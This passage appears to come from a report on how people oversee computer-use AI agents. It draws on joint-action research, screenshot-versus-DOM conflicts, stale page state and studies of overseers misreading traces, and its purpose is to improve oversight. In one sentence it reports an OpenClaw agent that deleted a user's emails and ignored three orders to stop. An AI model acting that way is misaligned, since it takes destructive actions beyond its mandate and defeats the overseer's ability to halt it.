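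A record of commitments would not show whether the user understood them. The objection about beliefs does not apply to that question, because the user certainly has beliefs. For the agent, the useful part of "knowing what the other knows" is that its behaviour should depend on what it has already told the overseer. A developer could test this by running the museum purchase twice, once with the refund terms in the approval request and once without, and having the user ask each time whether there is anything else to know before paying. An agent that keeps track should mention the refund terms when the request left them out, but need not repeat them otherwise.

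## Joint action between partners with unequal views

The user and the agent exchange information about the museum tickets, but they also coordinate their actions. The agent clicks, the museum's page changes, and the user steps in or lets the agent go on. Psychologists study this kind of coordination as joint action. The review article *Joint Action* repeats a common definition of it as any social interaction in which two or more people coordinate their actions in space and time to change their environment. Examples include carrying a sofa together and playing a duet.

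The definition is loose. *Response to Commentary* (Scharoun Benson and Bryden, 2018) mentions the complaint that it would include birds flocking. Butterfill (2017) notes that people walking side by side may fall into step, and that some joint actions involve no shared agency.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) sets a stricter test. The partners must intend to work together, and what each does must depend on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms fail this test, as do two researchers who each write half a paper and then join the halves, because they are working in parallel.

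Conversation passes this test, and Klein and colleagues build on Clark's account of it. But people in conversation have no script and can usually correct a mistake. In surgery, another of Klein and colleagues' examples, a surgeon cannot undo a cut. Buying a nonrefundable ticket is closer to surgery in this respect.

A user who sets a task and comes back an hour later has only delegated it. But when the agent asks for approval, its next step depends on the user's answer, and the answer depends on what the agent proposes. This mutual dependence meets the second half of the test for joint action. The first half requires an intention to work together, which software may not have, so it is more useful to ask whether the agent adjusts its behaviour to the user's.

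### A photocopier and its help system

In the photocopier study, Suchman examined a partnership between a user and a machine that could detect very little of what the user did. A computer attached to a large copier asked users about their originals and the copies they wanted, selected a plan for the job, and displayed instructions one step at a time. The designers wanted each instruction to appear when the user was ready for it. Suchman videotaped first-time users, including some in pairs because two people operating a copier together have to tell each other what they think is going on.

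The copier's sensors registered events such as a cover closing or a document entering the feeder, but not what was on the page or what the users said. Each display of instructions ended with an action the sensors could detect, and that action brought up the next display. Users took the new display as confirmation that they had followed all the previous instructions correctly, although the machine might have detected only the last step.

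The design often worked. Before each display, the program checked the job's requirements from the last step backwards and went to the first one not yet met. When one pair repeated a job with the document already in place, the program skipped the instructions they no longer needed.

Suchman divided the record of each session into four columns to find out where things went wrong. The two middle columns contain what was available to both sides, and the outer two what only one side had. The table below applies her framework to a pair who wanted four copies of a multi-page document. The instructions told them to load all the pages at once, but they expected to copy one page at a time.

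| User's actions the machine could not detect | User's actions the machine detected | Effects the user could see | Rationale in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to copy the pages one by one | Putting a document in the feeder | An instruction to press "Start" | The originals are loaded |
| Asking "So it made four of the first?" | Pressing "Start" | Four copies, and a message that the copies have been made | The job is complete |
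| Choosing page two for the next round | Removing a document, then inserting one | An instruction to remove the original | The originals must come out before the job can end |

By the third row, the users and the program were stuck. The users had loaded page two and were waiting for the copier to print it, but the program had registered a document in the feeder at the end of a job and was waiting for someone to remove it. One user read the instruction to remove the original as a description of what she had just done with page one.

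In what Suchman calls a garden path, the users made a mistake at the first step, but every display for some time afterwards matched what they believed. By the time they noticed trouble, its source was hard to find.

She also describes false alarms, in which users see an error where there is none. One pair wanted five copies of a bound document. The copier first had to make a single unbound master copy, and when it came out, the pair thought the job had failed. There was no fault, so the program displayed the next routine instruction, which did not help users who wanted to know what had gone wrong.

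Other users got into a loop by closing the whole lid assembly instead of a small cover inside it. This undid the previous step, so the copier displayed an earlier instruction again. One pair took it for a new instruction and concluded that they must have closed the cover properly. A person repeating an instruction would probably have rephrased it, and the new wording would have been a sign that something was wrong.

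### The framework redrawn for an agent

A computer-use agent does most of the work, and its overseer follows through a trace, an approval request and perhaps a live view. This puts the overseer in something like the position of the copier, which followed through a few sensors while a person did most of the work. But the positions are only partly reversed, because the agent also has little evidence of what the overseer is doing.

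Suchman's columns can be filled in for the museum purchase, assuming that the overseer has closed the live view:

| Moment | Only the overseer has | Overseer's actions that reach the agent | Agent's actions that reach the overseer | Only the agent system has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | The friend has not replied | A one-sentence request | A plan, if the product displays one | The developer's standing instructions |
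| Filling in the form | Whether anyone is watching | Nothing, unless the overseer steps in | "Set number of visitors to 2" | The page reading behind that entry |
| Asking for approval | Which museum the overseer has in mind | One click on "Approve" | "2 museum tickets, Saturday, $60" | The refund terms and `ref_15` |
| Finishing | Whether the tickets are what the user wanted | Nothing, unless the overseer replies | "Booking complete" | The confirmation page |

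Reading a trace can lead an overseer to miss an agent's mistake. Suppose the agent selects two child tickets by mistake. The trace reads "Set number of visitors to 2", then "Filled in contact details", then "Reached payment page". The overseer may infer from each entry that the previous step was correct, because the agent was able to continue. But the booking form also accepts child tickets, so being able to continue doesn't show that the agent chose the right ones. Similarly, the copier's feeder accepted one page when the instruction asked for all of them.

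The agent has a similar weakness. If it takes a lack of objections as a sign that it is on the right track, it will carry on in the same way whether the overseer is satisfied or not watching.

Unlike a modern agent, Suchman's copier could not process language. One pair who had already made their master copy wanted to skip the instructions for making it, so they lifted part of the machine and put it down again, hoping "it'll think we're done". A user can tell an agent that a step is finished, and the agent can ask what the user means, so the copier's cruder loops should be rarer with agents. Suchman's finding about confirmation is more likely to apply to agents, because it depends on people's habit of treating whatever happens next as a response to what they just did.

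### Building with the workspace hidden

Suchman's study shows how partners with unequal views go wrong, but it does not measure how much the unequal views hurt their performance. Clark and Krych (2004) measured this in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, using pairs of students and Lego. One student, the director, had a finished model of six to eight large blocks and told the other, the builder, how to copy it. The builder could not see the model. Twenty-eight pairs talked as they worked, and each pair built ten models. For half of these pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's blocks and hands from the director. Ten more directors taped their instructions, and ten builders later worked from the tapes, pausing and rewinding as much as they liked.

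Pairs averaged 90 seconds and 213 words per model when the director could see the workspace, compared with 194 seconds and 450 words when the barrier hid it. Being able to see each other's faces made no measurable difference.

The barrier had little effect on accuracy. Pairs made an error in five of 140 models with the workspace visible and in seven of 140 with it hidden. They compensated by checking more. In the one model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, checking that a block was in the right place took 5% of the time when the director could see it and 21% when they could not.

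The tapes led to far more mistakes, with errors in 39% of the models. The errors seem to have come from the tapes rather than the builders. One builder got all ten models wrong, and when Clark and Krych gave the same tape to a second builder, nine of the ten were wrong.

In this task, seeing the work mainly saved time, while being able to respond to each other helped partners avoid errors. A user who types one sentence and leaves is in much the same position as a director with a tape recorder. The sentence seems complete to the user, and nobody is there to point out what is missing. An agent can restore the exchange by asking questions, if someone is available to answer. But people may not compensate for a hidden workspace as well when their partner is a model. In the puzzle study with GPT-4.1, pairs without a shared view asked for fewer clarifications and solved fewer puzzles.

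The builders also had an easy way to ask for approval. Clark and Krych studied video of eight pairs and examined 332 moments when a builder's hands stopped moving. In about 40% of them, the builder was holding a block just above where they thought it should go. Directors treated nearly all such gestures as questions and answered with a "yes" or a correction such as "move it one notch".

Holding a block in the air requires hands and a shared table, but an agent could do something similar by highlighting the "Confirm" button on the live page, with the order and its refund terms in view, before the harness clicks. The overseer would then see what the agent was about to click while it was still easy to correct. A builder's hand moves slowly enough for a director to interrupt, but software can click before anyone has read the label, so the harness has to pause deliberately before clicking.

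A live view may also be less useful than being physically present. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (2004) reports that, in a line of research with realistic tasks, people who worked side by side consistently did better than people who relied on communication tools. Results were mixed when a video link supplied the shared view, as in an experiment where an expert helped someone repair a bicycle.

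### Knowing what a partner does not

In the Lego task, the director knew that the barrier was there, but it can be harder to remember that a partner cannot see something one can see oneself. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Boaz Keysar and colleagues (2000) seated a speaker and a listener on opposite sides of a set of shelves, with some compartments closed on the speaker's side so that only the listener could see into them. The speaker might ask for the small candle when the listener could see three, the smallest of which was hidden from the speaker. The speaker could only have meant the smaller of the other two, but eye-tracking showed that listeners considered the hidden candle and then had to correct themselves.

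This work is on the other side of a debate from Clark's. Clark and Krych list an earlier paper by Horton and Keysar among accounts in which speakers plan what they say without the listener's active help. The findings are still compatible, because Keysar's listeners started from their own view and then adjusted it, and Clark and Krych's pairs had time to adjust together.

An overseer who must decide quickly may not adjust for the difference between their view and the agent's. For example, a user could approve the art museum's form while thinking of the science museum, because the science museum's page is open in their own browser, in a tab that was never part of the agent's input.

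The same problem can affect the agent, as it can any listener with extra information, because a page's markup can contain things that visitors cannot see. If a user asks for "the cheapest ticket" and the markup includes a hidden student price, the agent may select a ticket that the user did not know existed. Eye tracking cannot be used on a model, but a developer could test for the problem by adding the hidden price to one of two otherwise identical pages and comparing the agent's choices.

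The better-informed partner can also volunteer information the other lacks. Vesper and Richardson (2014), in *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*, asked pairs to tap targets at the same time without speaking. Only one partner, the Leader, knew where the targets were. Leaders lifted their hands higher than they needed to, and higher still for more distant targets, so the movement gave a clue to the target's location. They did this only when the Follower had a full view of the movement.

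Robot designers have used exaggerated movement for a similar purpose, but a mouse click has no height to exaggerate. The signal also depends on people's long practice in reading each other's bodies. Agents could still benefit from the broader pattern, in which the Leaders made an extra effort to communicate what their partners could not see. In the museum purchase, neither side is the Leader throughout, because the agent has the refund terms and the user knows about the friend.

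Other research suggests that people keep a partner's task in mind even when they do not need to. In a Simon task, a person presses a left or right key according to a feature of a signal, such as its colour. People respond faster when an irrelevant cue, such as the signal's position, matches the side of the correct key. This effect largely disappears when a person has only one key. Natalie Sebanz and colleagues (2003), in *Representing Others' Actions*, found that the effect returned when a second person sat alongside and used the other key. They concluded that people represent a partner's actions much as they do their own.

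Researchers dispute whether the joint Simon effect shows that people track a partner's task. The review *The joint Simon effect* discusses whether such results require a specifically social mechanism, and Thomas Dolk and colleagues (2013) obtained a similar effect by placing a waving toy cat beside the participant. If a toy cat is enough, the effect is weak evidence that people track a partner's task. The effect is also a small difference in reaction time, measured in people sitting next to each other, so it gives little reason to expect that an overseer with the agent in another tab will automatically keep track of the agent's task.

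### Predicting, redirecting and repairing

Klein and colleagues looked at relay races, road traffic and high-school football, and identified three requirements for coordination. Partners must be able to predict each other reasonably well, have enough common ground, and be able to redirect each other when conditions change. These requirements rest on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to keep coordinating. It commits partners to looking for and repairing losses of common ground, and to telling the others before dropping out.

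They illustrate the compact with two drivers. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice. If Alice knows that he is following, she will drive more slowly and avoid a complicated short cut. If she does not know, she may lose him at the first set of lights. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way, so either of them should signal before leaving the convoy.

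According to *Psychological research on joint action*, children understand by the age of three that acting together creates obligations for each partner. Developers cannot assume that an agent will behave as if it understood this, so they have to build in specific behaviours, such as telling the user when the agent abandons a plan or when an instruction has dropped out of its input. The OpenClaw agent that began deleting Yue's emails gave no such signal. It also failed the redirection requirement, continuing despite three orders to stop.

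The compact also applies to the user. Users seldom tell the agent when they walk away from the screen. If they did, the agent could save its questions until they returned or stop before making a payment.

Klein and colleagues describe one failure so common that they call it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. Gary had given a talk in Scotland, and Dave was going to give the same talk in Vienna. Gary asked Veronica to send Dave the presentation, and she sent the slides. Gary had also meant the handouts for an exercise, which were in a separate file. The failure has four steps:

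1. Gary believes that Dave has the handouts.
2. Dave does not have them, and does not know that he should.
3. Dave therefore does not ask for them.
4. Gary takes the lack of a question as a sign that Dave has everything.

They discovered the problem the day before Dave's trip. The same thing can happen when an approval request omits the refund terms. The user doesn't know that special terms exist and so doesn't ask about them, and an agent that treats approval as informed consent has no reason to mention them.

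One remedy is to have the recipient of a request repeat it back. Klein and colleagues doubt that this would generally work, because Veronica would probably have described what she was sending only if she had been unsure, and then she could have asked. This objection is weaker for software, which can restate every task whether or not anything seems unclear. Klein and colleagues think it would have helped more if Gary had explained that he wanted Dave to run the same session. Explaining the purpose of a request also works well for agents. "Buy two tickets so that my friend and I can go on Saturday" gives an agent more reason to ask whether the friend has confirmed than "Buy two tickets" does.

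Questions can also fail when they are too general. In a flight simulation, a captain who suspected a fuel leak asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The plane was handling badly, but he could keep it level and assumed the others knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. The first officer said afterwards that the captain should have asked whether the plane was unbalanced. An overseer who asks an agent "Any problems?" is likely to get the same kind of answer, and would learn more by asking whether the price or terms had changed.

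### One proposal in different contexts

The same suggestion can have different consequences depending on who has the authority to decide and whether anyone is paying attention. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, express this in a formal model. A joint action in the model is a pair, consisting of what the AI does, such as offering advice or requesting authorization, and what the human does in response. The context is another pair, consisting of the level of autonomy and the human's level of attention. An interpretation function assigns an outcome to each combination, or marks the combination as invalid:

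`interpret((AI action, human action), (autonomy, attention)) = outcome`

Shekhar and colleagues work through five outcomes:

- Teleoperation: the human carries out the action.
- Full autonomy: the AI carries it out.
- Advice: the human follows the suggestion or does something else.
- Authorization: the AI carries out the action if the human accepts it, and otherwise the human takes over.
- Recovery: a fallback takes effect because the interaction has failed, for instance through low attention.

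An example with three bridges shows why attention matters. Left alone, the human would take a safe bridge worth 16.6 points, and the robot would take another worth about 120. A third bridge has a cost at first but a large reward later, and is worth 132 if the human accepts the robot's advice to cross it. If the human rejects the advice, they take the safe bridge. With a probability *p* that the human accepts, the expected value of giving the advice is:

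`132p + 16.6(1 − p)`

The advice is worth more than 120 only if *p* is at least about 0.90. Shekhar and colleagues suppose that *p* is 0.95 for an attentive human and 0.2 for an inattentive one, so the advice is worth about 126 when the human is attentive and about 40 when not. In a simulated grid with similar bridges, the best advice at one point changes from "left" to "down" once the human's attention is high enough.

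The figure of 132 is based on the robot's weighting, which gives later rewards almost full weight. The human in the example gives them a weight of only 0.2, which makes the third bridge worth 14.7, slightly less than the safe one. A human who rejects the advice is therefore choosing correctly by their own standard, and a designer who counts the rejection as a failure of attention is judging the human by the robot's weighting.

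The simulation replaced human participants with a formula whose acceptance rate depends on attention. The model assumes that attention is observable, but a harness usually receives only the overseer's click. The simulated human mostly accepts more requests as attention rises, whereas a real overseer may accept more when paying less attention.

Separating a proposal from its outcome is still useful for agent design, and it makes the description of each action important. In the model, the outcome type depends on the joint action and the context but not on the state of the task. If the proposed action is "click Confirm", the same rule applies whether or not the page offers refunds. A designer who wants the agent to request authorization only for nonrefundable purchases would have to include the refund terms in the action's definition.

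## Differences between the rendered screen and the agent's beliefs

A designer who writes the refund terms into an action's definition still relies on the agent to read the page correctly. Suppose the museum adds a fee, so that the user's screen shows a total of $64, and the agent carries on as if the total were $60. This can happen in three ways:

- The model's view of the page left out the new total.
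- The model received a screenshot showing $64, but took the total from an accessibility tree that still listed $60.
- The total was $60 when the harness captured the page, and changed before the click arrived.

A fuller view of the page would help only if the total was missing from the model's view. It would not help if the model had the right figure but used the wrong one, or if the page changed after the model viewed it.

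### What each view leaves out

Screenshots lose detail. In the desktop tests in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the harness shrank each screenshot from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 1280 by 720, so small grey type would have reached the model with fewer than half of its pixels. Agents also usually receive single snapshots, without sound or anything that happened between steps (*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, 2026). An "Only 2 left" notice that appears for a few seconds can come and go between captures. Screenshots also usually don't record whether a control is enabled, selected or in focus (*Tactile*, 2026), though greyed-out text may give a hint.

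Text views have other gaps. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial browser agent, reports that even well-known form builders had unlabelled buttons for opening a calendar. An accessibility tree also may not show which layer of a page is on top, so an agent may click something behind an open dialog. Accessibility data vary in coverage and noise between operating systems, so *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, relies on screenshots in its main tests.

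A text view can also list things that are not on the screen. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a hand-checked collection of Android screens in which 10.6% of the entries in the structure had no valid visual counterpart, and 37.4% of the screens contained at least one such "ghost".

### The Perception-Fusion Gap

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which source a model uses when the screenshot and the structure (any text view, such as the DOM or an accessibility tree) conflict. They treat the model's answer to a question about the page as its belief.

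The researchers built 735 probes. Each one combines a real screenshot, a page structure such as the DOM, and a question with a fixed set of answers. The correct answer is always what a person would see on the screen. In one probe, a highlighted control reads "Reservations". The researchers changed its text in the DOM to "Budget Truck" and left the screenshot alone. Because they changed only one source at a time, a model that switches its answer to "Budget Truck" must have relied on the edited text. They left 225 probes unedited because these came from 38 live websites where the DOM and the rendered page already disagreed.

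A model might answer "Budget Truck" simply because it cannot read the screenshot, so the researchers also asked each question with the screenshot alone. The Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG) covers only the probes that a model answers correctly in that condition. It is the share of them on which the model gives the structure's answer once it has both sources and they conflict:

`PFG = probes read correctly but answered from the structure / probes read correctly`

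OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 111 of 120 probes about web text correctly from the screenshot alone. When it also received a conflicting structure, it followed the structure on 57 of those 111:

`PFG = 57 / 111 ≈ 0.51`

GPT-5.4 gave an answer that contradicted the image in its input for about half of the text it could read. All seven models in the study showed the same weakness. InternVL3-8B had the largest gap, at 0.75, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B the smallest, at 0.30.

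The effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B traces to a single piece of text, the value that conflicts with the screenshot. Blanking out that value in the model's input returned the answer to what the screenshot showed in 63% of cases, compared with only 3% when the same amount of random text was blanked out.

Using the structure makes sense when the screenshot is unreadable. With the target blurred, two models scored 54% and 59% from the screenshot alone, and adding an accurate structure raised their scores to 95% and 100%. But the models also relied on the structure when the screenshot was clear, whereas two people given the same screenshots and structures followed the structure only 3% of the time.

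The comparison with people may be a little unfair to the models, because the researchers asked the people for the value on the screen but gave the models a neutral prompt. When they told GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was the authoritative source, its gap fell from 0.51 to 0.05.

Most of the models did much better with icons and switches on mobile screens, where five of the seven followed the picture in at least 80% of conflicts. The weakness is mainly with text, which includes prices, dates and refund terms.

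The strongest agents of late 2026 may have smaller gaps than the models tested, since GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model and the four open models are small. But size alone did not help in this study, where Qwen3-VL-30B had a gap of 0.71, more than twice that of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Outdated text and ghost controls

Conflicts that researchers create could be harsher than those on real pages, so the unedited probes are an important check. In some of these probes, a hidden label described a control differently from its visible text. The four open models followed the hidden label at most 8% of the time.

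Outdated text misled the models far more often. A crawler saved a page's DOM, waited while a clock, counter or price ticker changed, and then took a screenshot. The models followed the outdated DOM on 38% to 88% of these probes. The figures are rough because they come from 42 probes on 11 sites, but any page with a live count of remaining tickets could produce the same conflict between DOM and screenshot.

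In these probes, the screenshot was always the newer source. If a harness took the screenshot before reading the DOM, the DOM would be newer, and a standing instruction to trust the screenshot could make the agent use the older value. The model would need the capture time of each.

Two people checked 250 suspected Android ghosts and agreed that 114 were absent from the screen. Three of the four models reported these absent controls as visible in 75% to 99% of cases, while Qwen3-VL-30B did so in 19%. The 10.6% figure for Android entries may be too high, since the checkers confirmed fewer than half of the suspected ghosts.

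### From a wrong belief to a wrong click

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the same conflicts changed what agents did. They asked three open models to click the element with a particular label, but swapped that label with another element's in the structure, leaving the screenshot and the elements' positions unchanged. In 80% to 100% of cases, the models clicked the element that had the requested label in the structure. When the structure and screenshot matched, the models made errors in at most 5% of cases.

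A mistake like this could be hard to find in a trace. If the harness labels its log entries from the same structure, the trace will read "Selected Saturday" even though the overseer's screen shows the agent clicking Sunday.

An agent could in principle notice the mistake at the next step. To test this, the researchers ran short web tasks of up to six clicks and introduced a conflict only at the first click, after which every view was accurate. The models recovered from a wrong first click 41% to 63% of the time in tasks that needed a single correct click, but at most 3% of the time in tasks that needed two or more.

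These were simple practice tasks, and almost half of them involved pressing buttons in a set order, where a wrong first press may be hard to recover from. A booking form usually lets the user go back and change the date, but the agent has to notice that the date is wrong.

The researchers compared three remedies with no remedy at all. One was a prompt telling the model to give priority to the screenshot. Another cut the chosen element out of the screenshot, asked the model whether the cut-out showed the goal, and refused the click if it did not. The last made the same check but responded to a failure by searching the other elements on the screen for a match. The table gives the ranges for four open models on web tasks with swapped labels:

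| Remedy | Clicked the element the structure named | Failed to click the right element | Extra queries per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% | 0 |
| Prompt to trust the screenshot | 92–97% | 95–100% | 0 |
| Check, then refuse | 22–38% | 96–100% | 1 |
| Check, then search again | 28–43% | 56–75% | About 2 |

The prompt had almost no effect in this test, although a similar one had nearly closed GPT-5.4's gap when the model only had to answer questions. Here the models had to pick a numbered entry from the structure, so they were still choosing from a list with the wrong labels.

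Only searching again helped the agents complete more tasks, and it worked less well on crowded Android screens, where it needed three to six queries per action. The scoring counts a refusal as a failure, but a user about to buy a nonrefundable ticket would probably prefer a refusal to a wrong click. But the check also refuses correct clicks, and on Android screens where nothing conflicted, it raised one model's error rate to as much as 48%.

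### The interval between observation and action

Even if the agent reads everything correctly, its information is a few seconds old when it acts. The delay runs from when the harness captures the page to when the click arrives. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this delay on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. If the harness holds the click for approval, the delay also includes the overseer's response time.

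Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a precise condition for when a change during this interval matters. They write `Bind(a, s)` for the element or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. If the page is in state *s₁* at the start of the interval and *s₂* at the end, the action has changed its target when:

`Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)`

On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement can load over part of the page after the agent has chosen where to click, so the click opens the advertisement. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, built a form on which a banner appears after two seconds and pushes the "Continue" button down. A click aimed at the button's original position landed on the banner, and the agent missed the button in all 100 trials.

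Element identifiers can also become outdated. Vardanyan describes how a "Cancel" button with reference number 10 might be replaced by a "Delete" button with the same number. Vardanyan's system therefore adds a version number to each reference, so `1:10` means element 10 in version 1 of the page. A click with an old version number fails.

A button can also stay where it is while the consequences of pressing it change. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is deciding, so it presses the right button but buys a ticket the user had ruled out. Such changes happen on ordinary websites, but an attacker can also cause them.

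A long delay is not the only reason for these failures. Chen and Wang separate four cases, which can occur even when the model takes the same time to decide:

- Missed: the relevant information disappears before the agent observes it.
- Stale: newer information arrives before the decision is final, but the agent uses the older information.
- Invalidated: the decision is correct when it becomes final, but the page changes before the click arrives.
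- Late: the click arrives after the opportunity has closed.

A faster model would help with a late click, but an agent that misses a brief notice needs to watch the page between steps.

Su and colleagues estimated that agents using a large model and only screenshots acted on outdated screens in 17.4% of steps on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of mostly static desktop tasks. They inferred this from changes on the screen rather than by counting wrong clicks.

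### Checking again before the click

The obvious remedy is to check the page again just before the click. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the browser records changes to the page's elements and layout while the model decides. The harness reads this record immediately before acting, and if it shows any change, the harness cancels the click and alerts the user.

The check was tested on 14 cases with a sample agent from OpenAI, and each case was run ten times. Without the check, the agent failed in all 14 cases, even when a prompt warned it about page updates. With the check, it failed in none. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click because browsers offer no way to do both in one step.

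The test measured whether the agent acted on a changed page but not whether it then finished the task, so an agent that stopped at every change would have scored just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as refreshed advertisements, can cause unnecessary pauses.

Su and colleagues' results suggest that these pauses can lower an agent's success rate. They tested Xu's check, which compares screenshots from before and after the model's decision, on 49 web tasks with changing pages. The large model's success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3%, mainly on live dashboards and brief notifications, because the check could not distinguish a harmless refresh from a relevant change. The drop is not large compared with the variation between runs. In Xu's own tests, comparing screenshots caught almost none of the changes that left no visible trace.

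Su and colleagues' own system uses a small model to watch the screen and answer questions such as whether the target is still there. In a colour-matching game, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. The small model cancelled the click, which would have hit an orange square. On the desktop benchmark, the system reduced the share of steps on outdated screens from 17.4% to 8.3%. On the changing web pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, though this difference is also small compared with the variation between runs.

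After cancelling a click, the harness can have the model start again, but the page may change again while it does. Chen and Wang compared three responses to a change: keeping the original action, restarting the model, and updating only the outdated detail, such as the click's position. The table gives successes out of 100 for the model Qwen3.8-27B:

| What changed | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
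| A balloon drifted at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon drifted at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A login code changed once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A banner moved the button | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

Restarting added as much as six seconds, so it worked only when the page stayed still after the change. Updating took about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang had to write a separate update method for each kind of task. Updating also could not help when the right action had changed, as when a trading signal switched from "buy" to "sell".

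The same limit applies when an overseer has approved the action. If a banner pushes "Confirm" down the page, the harness can move the click to follow it, but if the total rises from $60 to $64, the harness should ask the overseer to approve the action again.

### Whether screenshots alone would be enough

If text views mislead agents, developers could supply only screenshots. The model would then have no outdated text to rely on instead of the picture, and its input would be much closer to what its overseer sees.

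Some of Zhang and colleagues' results support this. Two specialised agents that click at coordinates followed a conflicting structure in only 2% to 7% of cases, while a third, which selects elements from a list, did so in at least 96%. When the researchers held one model fixed and changed only how it specified its target, it followed the structure 11% of the time with coordinates and 98% with a text label.

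An agent that clicks at coordinates may still rely on more than screenshots. The same model tried to click an invisible element added to the structure 84% of the time, even when it gave coordinates. An agent that received no structure could not have made that mistake, so the result is a warning about agents that combine coordinates with a text view.

Giving up the text view reduces accuracy. When there was no conflict, that model made errors 43% of the time with coordinates and 4% with numbered elements. One of the specialised agents did much better, choosing correctly in 94% of web tests and 77% of Android tests. Vardanyan reports that vision models of late 2025 often missed the 24-pixel date cells in calendars, which the museum's booking form also uses. Newer models are probably better at this, but selecting the wrong day would still be an expensive mistake.

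The delay also affects agents that receive only screenshots, and those in Su and colleagues' tests acted on outdated screens. Clicking at coordinates makes layout changes riskier. Jiang and colleagues tested ten agents, and the seven that clicked at coordinates failed every case in which the layout changed. The other three targeted page elements and passed all of those cases, because a click on an element that has disappeared usually fails instead of landing on something else. All ten failed when a price or another value changed.

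A harness that supplies both the accessibility tree and a screenshot can compare them. If the tree lists a total of $60 and the screenshot shows $64, at least one of them is wrong or out of date, and the agent should read the page again before it asks anyone to approve the total.

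## What overseers understand from logs and approval requests

Even if the agent has read the museum's page correctly and has the right total, the user has to learn that total from a trace or an approval request. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, people often read such displays with some care and still misunderstood what the agent had done.

### Three items in the log, two in the cart

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, watch the live view, take over the browser and try again.

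Even with these controls, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations wrong. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two, as the live view would have shown.

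The aquarium errors were harder to see. For six participants, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

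The agent made its assumption by leaving the residents' box on the aquarium's website empty, and a log of actions does not normally list the boxes an agent left alone. The museum's refund terms present a similar problem, since the agent can buy the tickets without doing anything about refunds.

Most participants also found the record too long or repetitive. Eight of the 12 wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, so they would have had to go through that record without having watched the agent work. Some did not try to go through it. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust the result anyway.

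### Three ways to shorten a trace

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries. A Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A Citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to the supporting screenshots. A Specification had a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet and a list of the agent's assumptions. For example, if the task was to find a Friday train fare, one requirement would be that the search covered Friday. In a task about museum membership, the agent might assume that the family would bring no guests.

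Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

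The Flowchart is the closest of the three to an ordinary log, and people missed the most errors with it. Half of the participants explained at least one missed error by saying that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Sensible steps can still lead to a wrong answer if the agent carries one out badly, and a summary of the steps doesn't show that mistake. The Specification instead directs attention to the answer and what the user asked for.

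The Specification's advantage is less certain than it looks from the percentages, which correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each summary was used with different tasks, so the errors in the Specification's tasks may have been easier to find. People also spent over two minutes longer on each answer with the Specification and consulted the full trace more often, which may account for some of the improvement.

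### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The final design combined the Specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and an icon showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or found too little information. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new design. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

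Participants judged answers correctly 73% of the time with the standard trace (35 of 48 verdicts) and 77% with the new design (37 of 48). The detailed results imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference came from right answers, which participants rejected twice with the standard trace and never with the new design.

People who caught an error did so faster with the new design, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But those who missed an error were more confident in their mistake, with an average rating of 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

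Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report both differences in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. The change in time was −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12), which could be due to chance because the interval includes zero. The change in confidence was 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88), and its interval only just excludes zero.

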